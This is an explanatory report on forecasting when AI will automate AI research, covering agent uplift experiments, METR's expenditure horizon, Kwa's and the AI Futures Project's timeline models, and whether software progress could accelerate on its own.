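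Anthropic has also had agents research how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Each method was scored by the percentage of the performance gap it closed between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed their own experiments and closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. But people chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

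AI's ability to choose what to do next is harder to assess. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone down an unproductive path and asked models for a better next step. Another model, acting as judge and able to see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. On 127 moments at which the researcher had already made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. These results suggest that AI can help researchers recover from mistakes, but not that it has better judgement overall.

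Kirgis and colleagues tested the whole research process in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave similar results. Two case studies cannot establish a failure rate, and researchers may judge other people's answers to their own questions harshly. Still, the contrast with Anthropic's safety experiment suggests that agents are better at engineering than at producing findings that experts accept.

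### The expenditure horizon

Agents usually beat people on small budgets and fall behind on large ones. METR proposes measuring the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Unlike a time horizon, it includes the cost of experiments and counts partial progress.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each recent 1% reduction took about 16 hours of human work, worth about $2,500. It based this on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each record.

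Agents then tried to beat the March 2026 record with budgets of up to $10,000, most of which went on experiments. Opus 4.8 cut the time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%, which gives them expenditure horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. The older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when METR repeated the measurements. By comparison, METR values all the human work on the contest at about $250,000. The contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as mostly "fiddling with knobs" and would have accepted changes that account for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's.

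The dollar figures depend heavily on how much a human improvement is assumed to cost. If people can achieve a 1% gain for $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400. According to The Decoder, METR did not test newer models such as Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The experiment is good evidence that agents working alone had contributed little to this problem by mid-2026. But it did not test people working with agents, which is how most AI research now happens, so it puts no upper limit on how much agents add to a human team.

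### Better measurements

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures, several of which would supply numbers that forecasters now have to assume. Software that records how researchers spend their time would provide a measured figure to replace the 40% in the coding example. Trials comparing people, agents and mixed teams on the same tasks would fill the gap in METR's NanoGPT experiment. The paper also proposes tracking defects in AI-generated work. Time spent fixing these defects reduces the speed-up.

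Two other measures on their list are easier to collect: how a laboratory divides its compute among activities, and the share of its research spending that goes to compute. OpenAI has disclosed a little about the first. Cunningham and colleagues cite its July 2026 statement that the share of research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Without knowing the starting share, we can't tell whether it rose from, say, 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. The second measure is also ambiguous, because a laboratory would spend a larger share on compute if it simply trained larger models.

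Epoch AI's "Toward an O*NET for AI R&D" proposes a list of AI research tasks, modeled on O*NET, the US government's database of the tasks that make up each occupation. Laboratories could use the list to report automation task by task. In an article listed in *The future of AI*, Epoch AI's index of its forecasting work, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue that experiments are now the best way to improve the evidence.

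Cunningham and colleagues suggest one such experiment, in which a laboratory would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare their progress. Because that would be expensive, they also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Even rough answers would help estimate the exponent on labour, which determines whether a 4x gain for researchers speeds up AI progress by 1.17x or by much more.

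## Turning partial automation into a date

To turn an estimate of current uplift into a date, a forecaster must also assume how quickly the automated share of AI research rises as models improve, and how much that automation speeds up the next improvement. Thomas Kwa's February 2026 model for METR expresses both assumptions in two equations with eight parameters.

### Kwa's two equations

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

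f = 1/(1 + e^(−v·(ln(C·S) − ln E)))

The first equation is Jones's research equation, with research effort split into labour and compute. It divides labour, L, by 1 − f, where f is the automated share of tasks. This applies Amdahl's law, since people work only on the tasks that AI cannot do. The second equation is an S-shaped curve that gives f as a function of effective compute, C·S.

| Symbol | Meaning | Kwa's assumption |
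|---|---|---|
| S | Algorithmic efficiency | Growing 5x a year in January 2026 |
| C | Compute | Grows 2.6x a year until 2029, then slows from 2x a year in 2030 to 1.25x in 2058 |
| L | Human labour | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| f | Share of research tasks that AI automates | 0.25 to 0.5 in January 2026 |
| α and ζ | Returns to labour and to compute | Sum of 0.8 to 1, with labour's part 12% to 35% of it |
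| β | How fast ideas get harder to find | 0.3 to 1 |
| 1/v | How slowly capability turns into automation | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| E | Effective compute at which AI automates half the tasks | Follows from the starting value of f |

The least familiar of these, 1/v, determines how much effective compute must grow to raise automation from 50% to 73%. The growth factor is e^(1/v), which is 4.5 at the low end of Kwa's range and 67 at the high end. He runs the model many times, drawing values at random from the ranges.

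### A first estimate by hand

Suppose AI automated 40% of research tasks in January 2026 and the target is 99%. On this kind of S-shaped curve, the log odds of the automated fraction f, ln(f/(1 − f)), rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. The log odds are −0.4 at 40% and 4.6 at 99%, a difference of 5.0. With 1/v at 2.8, the natural logarithm of effective compute must rise by 5.0 × 2.8 = 14, so effective compute must grow by a factor of about 1.2 million.

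If efficiency grows 5x a year and compute 2.6x, the natural logarithm of their product rises by 1.61 + 0.96 = 2.57 a year. A rise of 14 would then take 14 / 2.57 = 5.5 years, which gives a date of mid-2031.

That estimate holds both growth rates constant. The next table adds the rest of the model one piece at a time, with α at 0.21, ζ at 0.69 and β at 0.65, all near the middle of Kwa's ranges.

| What the calculation includes | Date of 99% automation |
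|---|---|
| Constant growth in efficiency and compute | Mid-2031 |
| Compute growth drops to about 2x a year from 2029 | Autumn 2031 |
| Ideas also get harder to find, while staff and compute keep growing | Mid-2033 |
| Automation also adds to research labour | Autumn 2032 |

The last row agrees with Kwa's own median, which he gives as mid-2032 in one place and late 2032 in another.

Feedback from automation brings the date forward by only about nine months. As automation rises from 40% to 99%, the share of work left to people falls from 0.6 to 0.01, which makes each human researcher 60 times as productive. But research output scales with that productivity to the power 0.21, so it rises only 2.4x from this cause. When automation reaches 99%, efficiency is growing about 2.7x a year, still more slowly than at the start.

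The choice of target affects the forecast date more than the feedback does. With the same parameters, the model predicts that AI will automate 90% of research tasks at the beginning of 2029 and 99.9% at the end of 2036, nearly eight years later. Both thresholds are defensible. The model never reaches 100%, so someone has to decide how much human work can remain before the milestone counts as met.

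Kwa found that β and 1/v affect the median date most. Setting β at 0.9 moves the median to 2034, and 1/v would have to exceed 3.6 to move it to 2036. The split between labour and compute has little effect because both grow quickly. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. That is a strong claim to base on guessed ranges and about 15 hours of work. He also could not test the model on earlier data, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

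### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson published a precursor to Kwa's approach in 2023. He took the compute requirement for AGI from Cotra's biological anchors and asked how much less effective compute an AI would need to automate the first 20% of tasks. As automation rises from 20% to 100% in the model, AI does more and more of the research on software and chips, and the extra research shortens the time left until full automation. With the settings Davidson chose, the median date for AGI was 2040.

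The increase in effective compute needed to go from 20% to 100% automation, which forecasters call the effective compute gap, largely determines how abrupt the change is. If the gap is a factor of 10,000 and effective compute grows 7.8x a year, crossing it takes 4.5 years. If automation doubles the logarithmic growth rate halfway across, crossing it takes 3.4 years.

Kwa's 1/v has the same role. At a value of 2.8, going from 20% to 99% automation takes about seven orders of magnitude more effective compute. It takes about four at the low end of his range and eleven at the high end. A forecaster who thinks AI will go from useful assistant to near-complete replacement within two or three orders of magnitude should therefore expect earlier dates than either end of the range implies.

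John Crox found that measured growth rates move the 2040 median up to about 2030, so the 2040 figure is now of historical interest. The 2030 date still depends on the requirement borrowed from biology, which the AI Futures Project set out to avoid.

### The AI Futures Model and research taste

The AI Futures Project's model, first released in December 2025, has 33 parameters and separates two skills that Kwa combines. The first is coding, which determines how quickly a laboratory can run experiments. The second is research taste, the ability to choose directions, pick experiments worth running and learn the right things from the results.

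Once AI writes all the code, a laboratory soon has more experiments ready to run than its computers can handle, and better coding adds little. Better taste still helps, because it lets a researcher get more from the same computers. In August 2026 Eli Lifland, who works on the model, estimated that a top researcher gets 4 times as much value from each experiment as a median researcher does, up from 3.7. With an exponent of 0.21, matching that gain through labour alone would take more than 700 times as much labour.

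The model's milestones follow from this division.

| Milestone | The bar |
|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | The leading AI company would rather dismiss its software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | It surpasses the company's best human researcher by twice the margin separating that person from the median one |
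| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | It is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | It surpasses the best people by twice the margin separating them from the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

TED-AI is the milestone closest to AGI, and the group uses it as its definition of AGI. But the link from the research milestones to TED-AI is weak, because the model tracks how good AI is at AI research and converts that into general ability using what its developers call a very rough translation.

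AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had assumed that time horizons double every 5.5 months, but the horizons had been lengthening faster, so Kokotajlo cut his doubling time to 4 months and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The evidence did not require this second change, which brings his date forward by about six months if horizons double every four months.

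### Why one parameter moves the date from 2028 to 2049

The original version set the effective compute needed for an automated coder by extrapolating METR's time horizons to a chosen length. One parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", determines whether each doubling of the horizon takes more or less progress than the one before. Kwa found that, with plausible values of this parameter, the automated coder could arrive anywhere from 2028 to 2049.

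The range is wide because the parameter compounds with each doubling. Claude Mythos Preview managed 3.1 hours at 80% reliability, and reaching three working years, or 6,000 hours, would take 10.9 more doublings. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 20% longer than the last, the tenth takes about 21 months. Slower growth of compute in the 2030s would stretch the late doublings further, so a modest change in the parameter can push the date to 2049.

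Past data can't determine the value, because the most recent horizons are the least certain. Some forecasters doubt that any finite horizon corresponds to replacing a company's engineers.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, responded in August by adding two other ways to set the requirement, company revenue and coding uplift, and they give uplift the most weight. For the simple version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo's medians are a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20x. The doubling time applies to uplift minus 1, the part of the speed-up that AI adds. This has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25 doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, which gives May 2028 for an automated coder.

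With fewer than half as many doublings to go, the same uncertainty about their length does much less damage.

| Each doubling, compared with the last | From time horizon: 10.9 doublings, the first taking 4 months | From uplift: 4.25 doublings, the first taking 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | Mid-2028 | Early 2028 |
| The same | Late 2029 | May 2028 |
| 10% longer | Spring 2032 | September 2028 |
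| 20% longer | Autumn 2036 | January 2029 |

However, some of the uncertainty now lies in the estimate of uplift, which comes mostly from surveys and judgement, whereas horizons come from timed tasks. If today's uplift is only 1.04x, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the date moves to spring 2030. If it is 4x, as Anthropic's staff reported, the date is September 2027.

The doubling time is also poorly supported. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which implies that the excess over 1x doubled about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was well above the company's usual trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again, to five, partly out of deference to colleagues. But the 1.25x figure is a median among heavy users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the 4x figure is a geometric mean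 from a different survey. Small errors in uplift also have a large effect on the doubling time when uplift is close to 1x. If the true starting figure were 1.5x, the rise to 4x would have taken 2.6 doublings rather than 3.6.

A reader of the August update raised the more basic objection that a large uplift doesn't show that AI can work without people. Under Amdahl's law, a 20x speed-up means people still do 5% of the original work, and if that 5% is essential, a company that dismissed them would produce nothing. The AI Futures Model avoids this problem by having its automation curve level off above 100%, so that AI eventually masters every coding task. Kwa's curve approaches 100% but never reaches it. The evidence so far fits both curves, because they differ mainly in the last few percent.

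The third estimate uses revenue. The leading company's annual revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the forecasters guess how much a company would earn on reaching the milestone. They also expect growth to slow to five- to sevenfold a year. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. The agreement is some evidence for those dates, but the same people chose the parameters for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured the dates they already expected.

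In the simulations, the chance of an automated coder was 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, was less confident and lowered these probabilities to 60% and 80%.

The group also compared events with *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025 in which coding is automated at the start of 2027. By August 2026 it judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the scenario's first 1.75 years take 2.33 years, and the automated coder arrives in mid-2027. At 60%, it arrives in early 2028. This check uses more kinds of evidence than the other methods, but it assumes that the scenario is wrong only about speed.

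### The November 2026 revision

Three months later, the forecasts moved by years because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic's capability scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. According to The Indian Express, METR spent 11 weeks on the investigation, was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

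METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Since 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI makes Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. A 1.7x speedup in overall progress is a much larger effect than a 1.7x gain in staff productivity. Under Kokotajlo's August parameters, the most aggressive in the group, the chance of such an acceleration by November was less than 4%.

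Kwa's model would not have predicted this either. In it, with the central values used above, AI speeds up the growth of effective compute by only about 1.1x in November 2026.

Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of turning the new estimate into a date for a superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
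| Extend staff's reports of their own uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the levels of automation that Anthropic reports | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson | During 2027, if software progress can sustain itself |
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model with a 1.7x acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

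All the forecasters in the group now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. According to *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi's blog post on the reaction to METR's assessment, Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher had been about 2030. Thezvi puts the chance of reaching that milestone in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

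The six dates' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the dates describe one company over about a year and most rely on METR's estimate, Anthropic's own figures or both. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the 80% figure.

Another problem with the last row of the table is that keeping only the runs that match 1.7x assumes 1.7x is correct. When a measurement is very unlikely under a model, the usual response is to doubt both. Suppose the chance of a true 1.7x was 4% beforehand, and that an assessment like METR's would report it 80% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were not. The chance that it is true is then 0.032/(0.032 + 0.096), or 25%. The 80% and 10% are invented, and a forecaster who trusts METR more will get a higher figure. But even METR would not be surprised if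 total progress had sped up by as little as 1.3x or as much as 3x. If the acceleration is real and the model is simply wrong, filtering its runs doesn't help much either, because the surviving runs reach 1.7x through unusual parameters rather than through whatever the model left out.

The filtered median also moves later when Lifland and colleagues further require a 1.2x acceleration in May 2026, because runs that reach 1.7x by November usually show faster growth than that.

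### Whether the acceleration has another cause

Faster growth in experimental compute could explain part of the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in compute for experiments. A laboratory has good reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubling the growth of experimental compute speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.24, even if AI's contribution stays the same.

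That would matter for the date, since a laboratory can't keep raising the growth rate of its experimental compute for long. But it doesn't explain all of the acceleration, because dividing 1.9 by 1.24 still leaves about 1.5x.

Tadepalli also doubts that AI has raised researchers' productivity enough to account for the rest. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them 12 times as productive. Tadepalli had earlier shown that making each researcher 7 times as fast would account for most of what METR found, but he now thinks a gain that large is implausible. In Greenblatt's model, it would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, than its best AI models.

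OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to use its latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful. The median respondent would give up 40% of headcount or 30% of the team's compute. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3x for each researcher and 1.10x to 1.12x for overall progress. Comparing 1.3x with the 7x figure is a little unfair to the latter, because OpenAI's baseline already included a useful model and the survey covered a different company. Still, these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Asking about a trade is also better than asking for a multiple, because it makes respondents consider what they would lose.

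His other objection is about what happens after AI research is automated. The AI Futures Model treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to TED-AI as more AI research, so evidence of faster research brings both dates forward. People with long timelines generally dispute that assumption. They expect progress in other fields to be limited by how quickly laboratories can collect data from the world, which METR's assessment doesn't address. This objection matters more than the first for forecasting AGI, because a forecaster could accept every figure in METR's assessment, expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and still place AGI in the 2030s.

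Naam's evidence that agents do far worse on real research than on benchmarks counts mainly against dates based on time horizons, because dates based on uplift already reflect messy work if the uplift is measured well.

### What simple and detailed models leave out

Kwa's model does not model research taste separately. It treats taste as part of ordinary labour, which has a small exponent, so it shows slower progress after the coding milestone than there would be if AI acquired better taste than any person. Kwa therefore offers the model as a forecast of when AI will automate research, not of how fast events would move afterwards. He also leaves out the effect of economic growth on AI investment, which Epoch AI's GATE model includes.

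Kwa made several choices to keep the forecast conservative. In his model, automated tasks cannot substitute at all for the ones that remain, whereas the AI Futures Model allows slight substitution. His model also never lets capability grow faster than its inputs allow. His choice to multiply powers of labour and compute is less conservative, because it means that enough compute can make up for any shortage of labour, while the AI Futures Model treats the two as slight complements. He thinks this hardly affects the result, because the ratio between them changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period.

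The detailed model can represent all of this, but its detail makes errors hard to find. Until August 2026 it ignored the time needed to train a new AI model before better algorithms could take effect, which made very fast progress look too likely. When the AI Futures Project replaced its *AI 2027* model in December 2025, its dates for full coding automation moved three to five years later, mainly because of better modelling rather than new evidence. The old model had not properly allowed for ideas getting harder to find. Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November, then back to much earlier dates in 2026. Shifts of that size are a better guide to the uncertainty than the spread of results from any one set of simulations.

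Kwa built his model as a simplification of the AI Futures Project's, took parameter guesses from existing models and approximated the project's path for compute after 2030, so his 2032 date isn't independent support for the project's dates from the same period. But his result does show that a model can produce a date in the early 2030s without 33 parameters, superexponential time horizons or superhuman taste.

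Neither model includes a deliberate slowdown. Since August the AI Futures Project has stated that its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, its forecasters had not been clear about this, and some had assumed something different. The assumption could now prove wrong, since Anthropic's chief executive has called for a voluntary global slowdown and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI have supported him. If companies or governments halved the pace of progress from the start of 2028, 99% automation in the worked example would arrive in mid-2037 instead of autumn 2032.

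## Testing whether software progress could keep accelerating on its own

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good gave a famous answer to the question of what would happen if AI took over AI research. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so Good argued that this machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

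Cunningham and colleagues reply that the explosion may not follow. The second machine is a better designer than the first, but the remaining improvements are harder because the first has already made the easy ones. If the difficulty grows faster than the designers' ability, each generation takes longer than the last, even with no people involved. A shortage of chips or other inputs could also slow the process.

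They test for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion when better software alone drives the acceleration and hardware is fixed.

### Deriving the condition

The condition follows from the research equation, dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β). Once AI does all the research, R is the number of AI researchers that the available chips can run. With fixed hardware, that number is proportional to the efficiency of the software, A. Replacing R with A and dividing both sides by A gives

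growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises as software improves only if λ is greater than β, so the condition is

r = λ/β > 1

This ratio, the returns to software research (r), is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. If r is 1.4, doubling all the research ever done makes software 2.6 times as efficient. The same chips can then run 2.6 times as many AI researchers, which is more than the next doubling requires. If r is 0.7, they can run only 1.6 times as many, and progress slows.

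The table shows how long successive doublings of software efficiency take if the first takes six months. Here λ is 0.7, so β is 1 when r is 0.7 and 0.5 when r is 1.4.

| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 7.4 months | 6 months | 5.2 months |
| Third | 9.1 months | 6 months | 4.5 months |
| Fifth | 13.8 months | 6 months | 3.4 months |
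| Tenth | 39 months | 6 months | 1.7 months |
| Total for all ten | 15 years | 5 years | 2.9 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. The two outer columns are far apart by then, but after two doublings they differ by only about two months, so it would be hard to tell early on which case was happening.

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. An r of 1.4 could also come from a λ of 0.35 and a β of 0.25. Each doubling would then take 7% less time than the one before, instead of 13%.

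An r below 1 doesn't rule out dramatic progress either, because automation could cause a large one-off jump in its pace. If automation made software progress ten times faster overnight and r was 0.7, the pace would return to its old level after about 11 doublings in software efficiency, a roughly 2,000-fold gain. Those doublings would take just under two years, compared with five and a half at the old pace.

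### Estimates of r

In the steady state, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research input, both in logarithms.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares his estimate with earlier ones. Two come from reports for the research organisation Forethought, one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson and the other by Davidson and Thomas Houlden. The others come from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's survey of ways to estimate idea production and from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's article on the need for experiments.

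| Source | Domain | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of AI on fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
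| Eth and Davidson (2025) | Several domains | None | 1 to 4 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below 1. The estimate for language models is the most relevant to current AI and the most favourable to an explosion, but it depends on measurements of algorithmic progress that Ho himself considers flawed.

The choice of research input can change the answer. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows 2.5x a year, or 0.92 in logarithms. He divides this by 0.86, the growth in staff at the leading laboratories, to get an r of 1.07. If research input also includes experimental compute, it grows at about 1.15 and r falls to 0.8. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year, which gives an r of 4.4. The right denominator depends partly on how much of each laboratory's progress comes from its own staff rather than from ideas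 it picks up elsewhere.

These estimates also come from years when compute was growing. If the gains depended on that growth, r would be lower with fixed hardware. In Kwa's model for METR, for instance, labour has an exponent of 0.21, and the worked example uses a β of 0.65, so AI labour alone would give an r of only 0.32.

### How much research each point of capability buys

Cunningham and colleagues don't assume that AI already does all the research. They divide the feedback loop into three steps and multiply the strengths of the steps:

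returns to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained per unit of log efficiency > 1

They take the returns to research to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research input have both been growing about 3x a year. They estimate the last term at 6.5, so doubling efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by about 4.5 points. The loop sustains itself if each point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least about 15% more productive.

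To estimate the actual gain, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Evidence from that time did not clearly show that engineers got any uplift. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift, which works out to about 9% per point (ln 4 / 16). Multiplying by 6.5 gives a loop strength of 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires. Reaching that threshold would have required an uplift of about 12x over the same 16 points.

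The 9% figure is probably too high as an average. The fourfold uplift is self-reported and applies to staff, who are only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries are about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour's contribution to research matches that share, a fourfold gain for staff multiplies research effort by only 1.6, or 3% per point.

But the average would not show a recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising. Reported uplift at Anthropic went from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. At 14 ECI points a year, that period covers about eight points, which implies a gain of 14% per point, just below the threshold. Those survey results are a weak basis for a trend and cover only staff productivity, so they justify further measurement but don't show that software progress is close to accelerating on its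 own.

The threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. If efficiency has grown 10x a year, as Ho guesses, the returns to research are 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold falls to about 7%. A gain of 9% a point would then be enough, but 3% would not.

The ECI trend offers a partial check on the 10x figure. If efficiency grew 10x a year while training compute grew 5x, the index should have risen about 25 points a year, far more than the measured 14. With no growth in training compute, it should have risen 15. The 10x figure therefore fits only if training compute has recently grown very little. This is possible, but laboratories publish too little to confirm it.

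### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli objects to treating research ability as a single quantity. In the standard model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates two ways AI can improve. "Capability" is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and "efficiency" is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

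Efficiency alone can't sustain an explosion because the tasks that only people can do become the bottleneck, and capability alone can't because a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. The table uses his formula to show research capacity as a multiple of what the human staff could do alone. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is set to 0.61, which makes tasks complements.

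| AI labour available | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the human staff | 4.3x | 11x | 11x |
| 1,000 times the human staff | 5.8x | 206x | 960x |

If AI can do only half the tasks, multiplying AI labour a hundredfold adds little. If AI labour is ten times the staff, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% adds nothing, because the chips are already fully used. Tadepalli therefore calculates separate returns for efficiency and capability, and an explosion requires both to exceed 1.

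The returns to efficiency are the 1.07 in the table of estimates. Tadepalli wants to know how fast AI is becoming cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance, since that determines how many AI researchers the chips can support. He averages four growth rates:

| Evidence | Growth a year, in logarithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Prices of open models at a fixed score, after removing hardware gains | 1.17 | 1/2 |
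| Pretraining compute for language models | 0.99 | 1/6 |
| Training compute for image classifiers | 0.92 | 1/6 |
| Training gains that do not depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 |

The result is sensitive to the weights. Weighting all four equally lowers the returns to 0.92, and leaving out the last one raises them to 1.26, so the evidence can't show whether efficiency is above or below the threshold.

For capability, Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizons and assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. He estimates how research hours are spread across tasks of different lengths using 96 tasks that METR timed people on. By his estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people.

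The logarithm of the horizon has risen by 1.93 a year since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. Multiplying these two figures by 1.31, the exponent from his fit, gives the rate at which the human-only share of work shrinks, about 1.16 a year. Dividing that rate by the growth of research input, 0.86, and by 1 − σ, or 0.39, gives capability returns of about 3.45.

That result is less secure than it looks, because only 15 tasks, all longer than four hours, determine the exponent. Including all tasks longer than one hour lowers the exponent to 0.52 and the returns to 1.4. Keeping the original exponent but assuming that tasks cannot substitute for one another at all also gives returns of 1.4. Making both changes lowers the returns to 0.5.

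Reliability could matter as much. Tadepalli uses 50% horizons, noting that Kwa and colleagues found the same doubling time at 80%. But in OpenAI's data on real research, the 80% horizon hardly grew between March and October. Growth that slow would reduce the capability returns to about 0.8. This calculation is rough because Tadepalli's fit covers tasks of more than four hours, but it shows that capability could still be the bottleneck if research needs dependable agents.

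Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges that span the published evidence. Efficiency returns exceeded 1 in 56% of them, capability returns in 85%, and both in 49%. He says the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose and on a model that leaves out experimental compute. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency returns were weaker than capability returns in 80% of simulations.

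### Why the thresholds differ

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is still too weak to sustain acceleration, while Tadepalli finds about even odds in his simulations. These results are compatible because Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much recent gains in capability have raised research effort, whereas Tadepalli's conditions describe what eventually happens if past rates of improvement continue. When AI can do few research tasks, a better model may add too little to sustain acceleration, but the loop could become strong enough later as the share of work that needs people shrinks.

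They also disagree about the value of running more AI researchers on the same chips. Tadepalli considers this essential because a fixed population of AI researchers cannot keep up as ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues leave it out of their main calculation and add it as a second feedback loop in an appendix. They think that loop is weak for now because AI agents trying to speed up NanoGPT training made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. If the same happens in other research, cheaper copies of current models would help much less than better models.

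Tadepalli's model has the opposite weakness in how it handles better AI models. It treats an AI with better research taste than any person only as more efficient at choosing experiments, so it leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman taste. It also never reaches full automation, since people always keep some share of the tasks.

The most useful missing measurement is the rate of efficiency progress in frontier models. Tadepalli calculates that knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a simulation ends in an explosion, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. Explosions occur in 85% of the simulations in the top fifth for efficiency progress and in none of those in the bottom fifth. Cunningham and colleagues also put the growth of algorithmic efficiency among the biggest unknowns.

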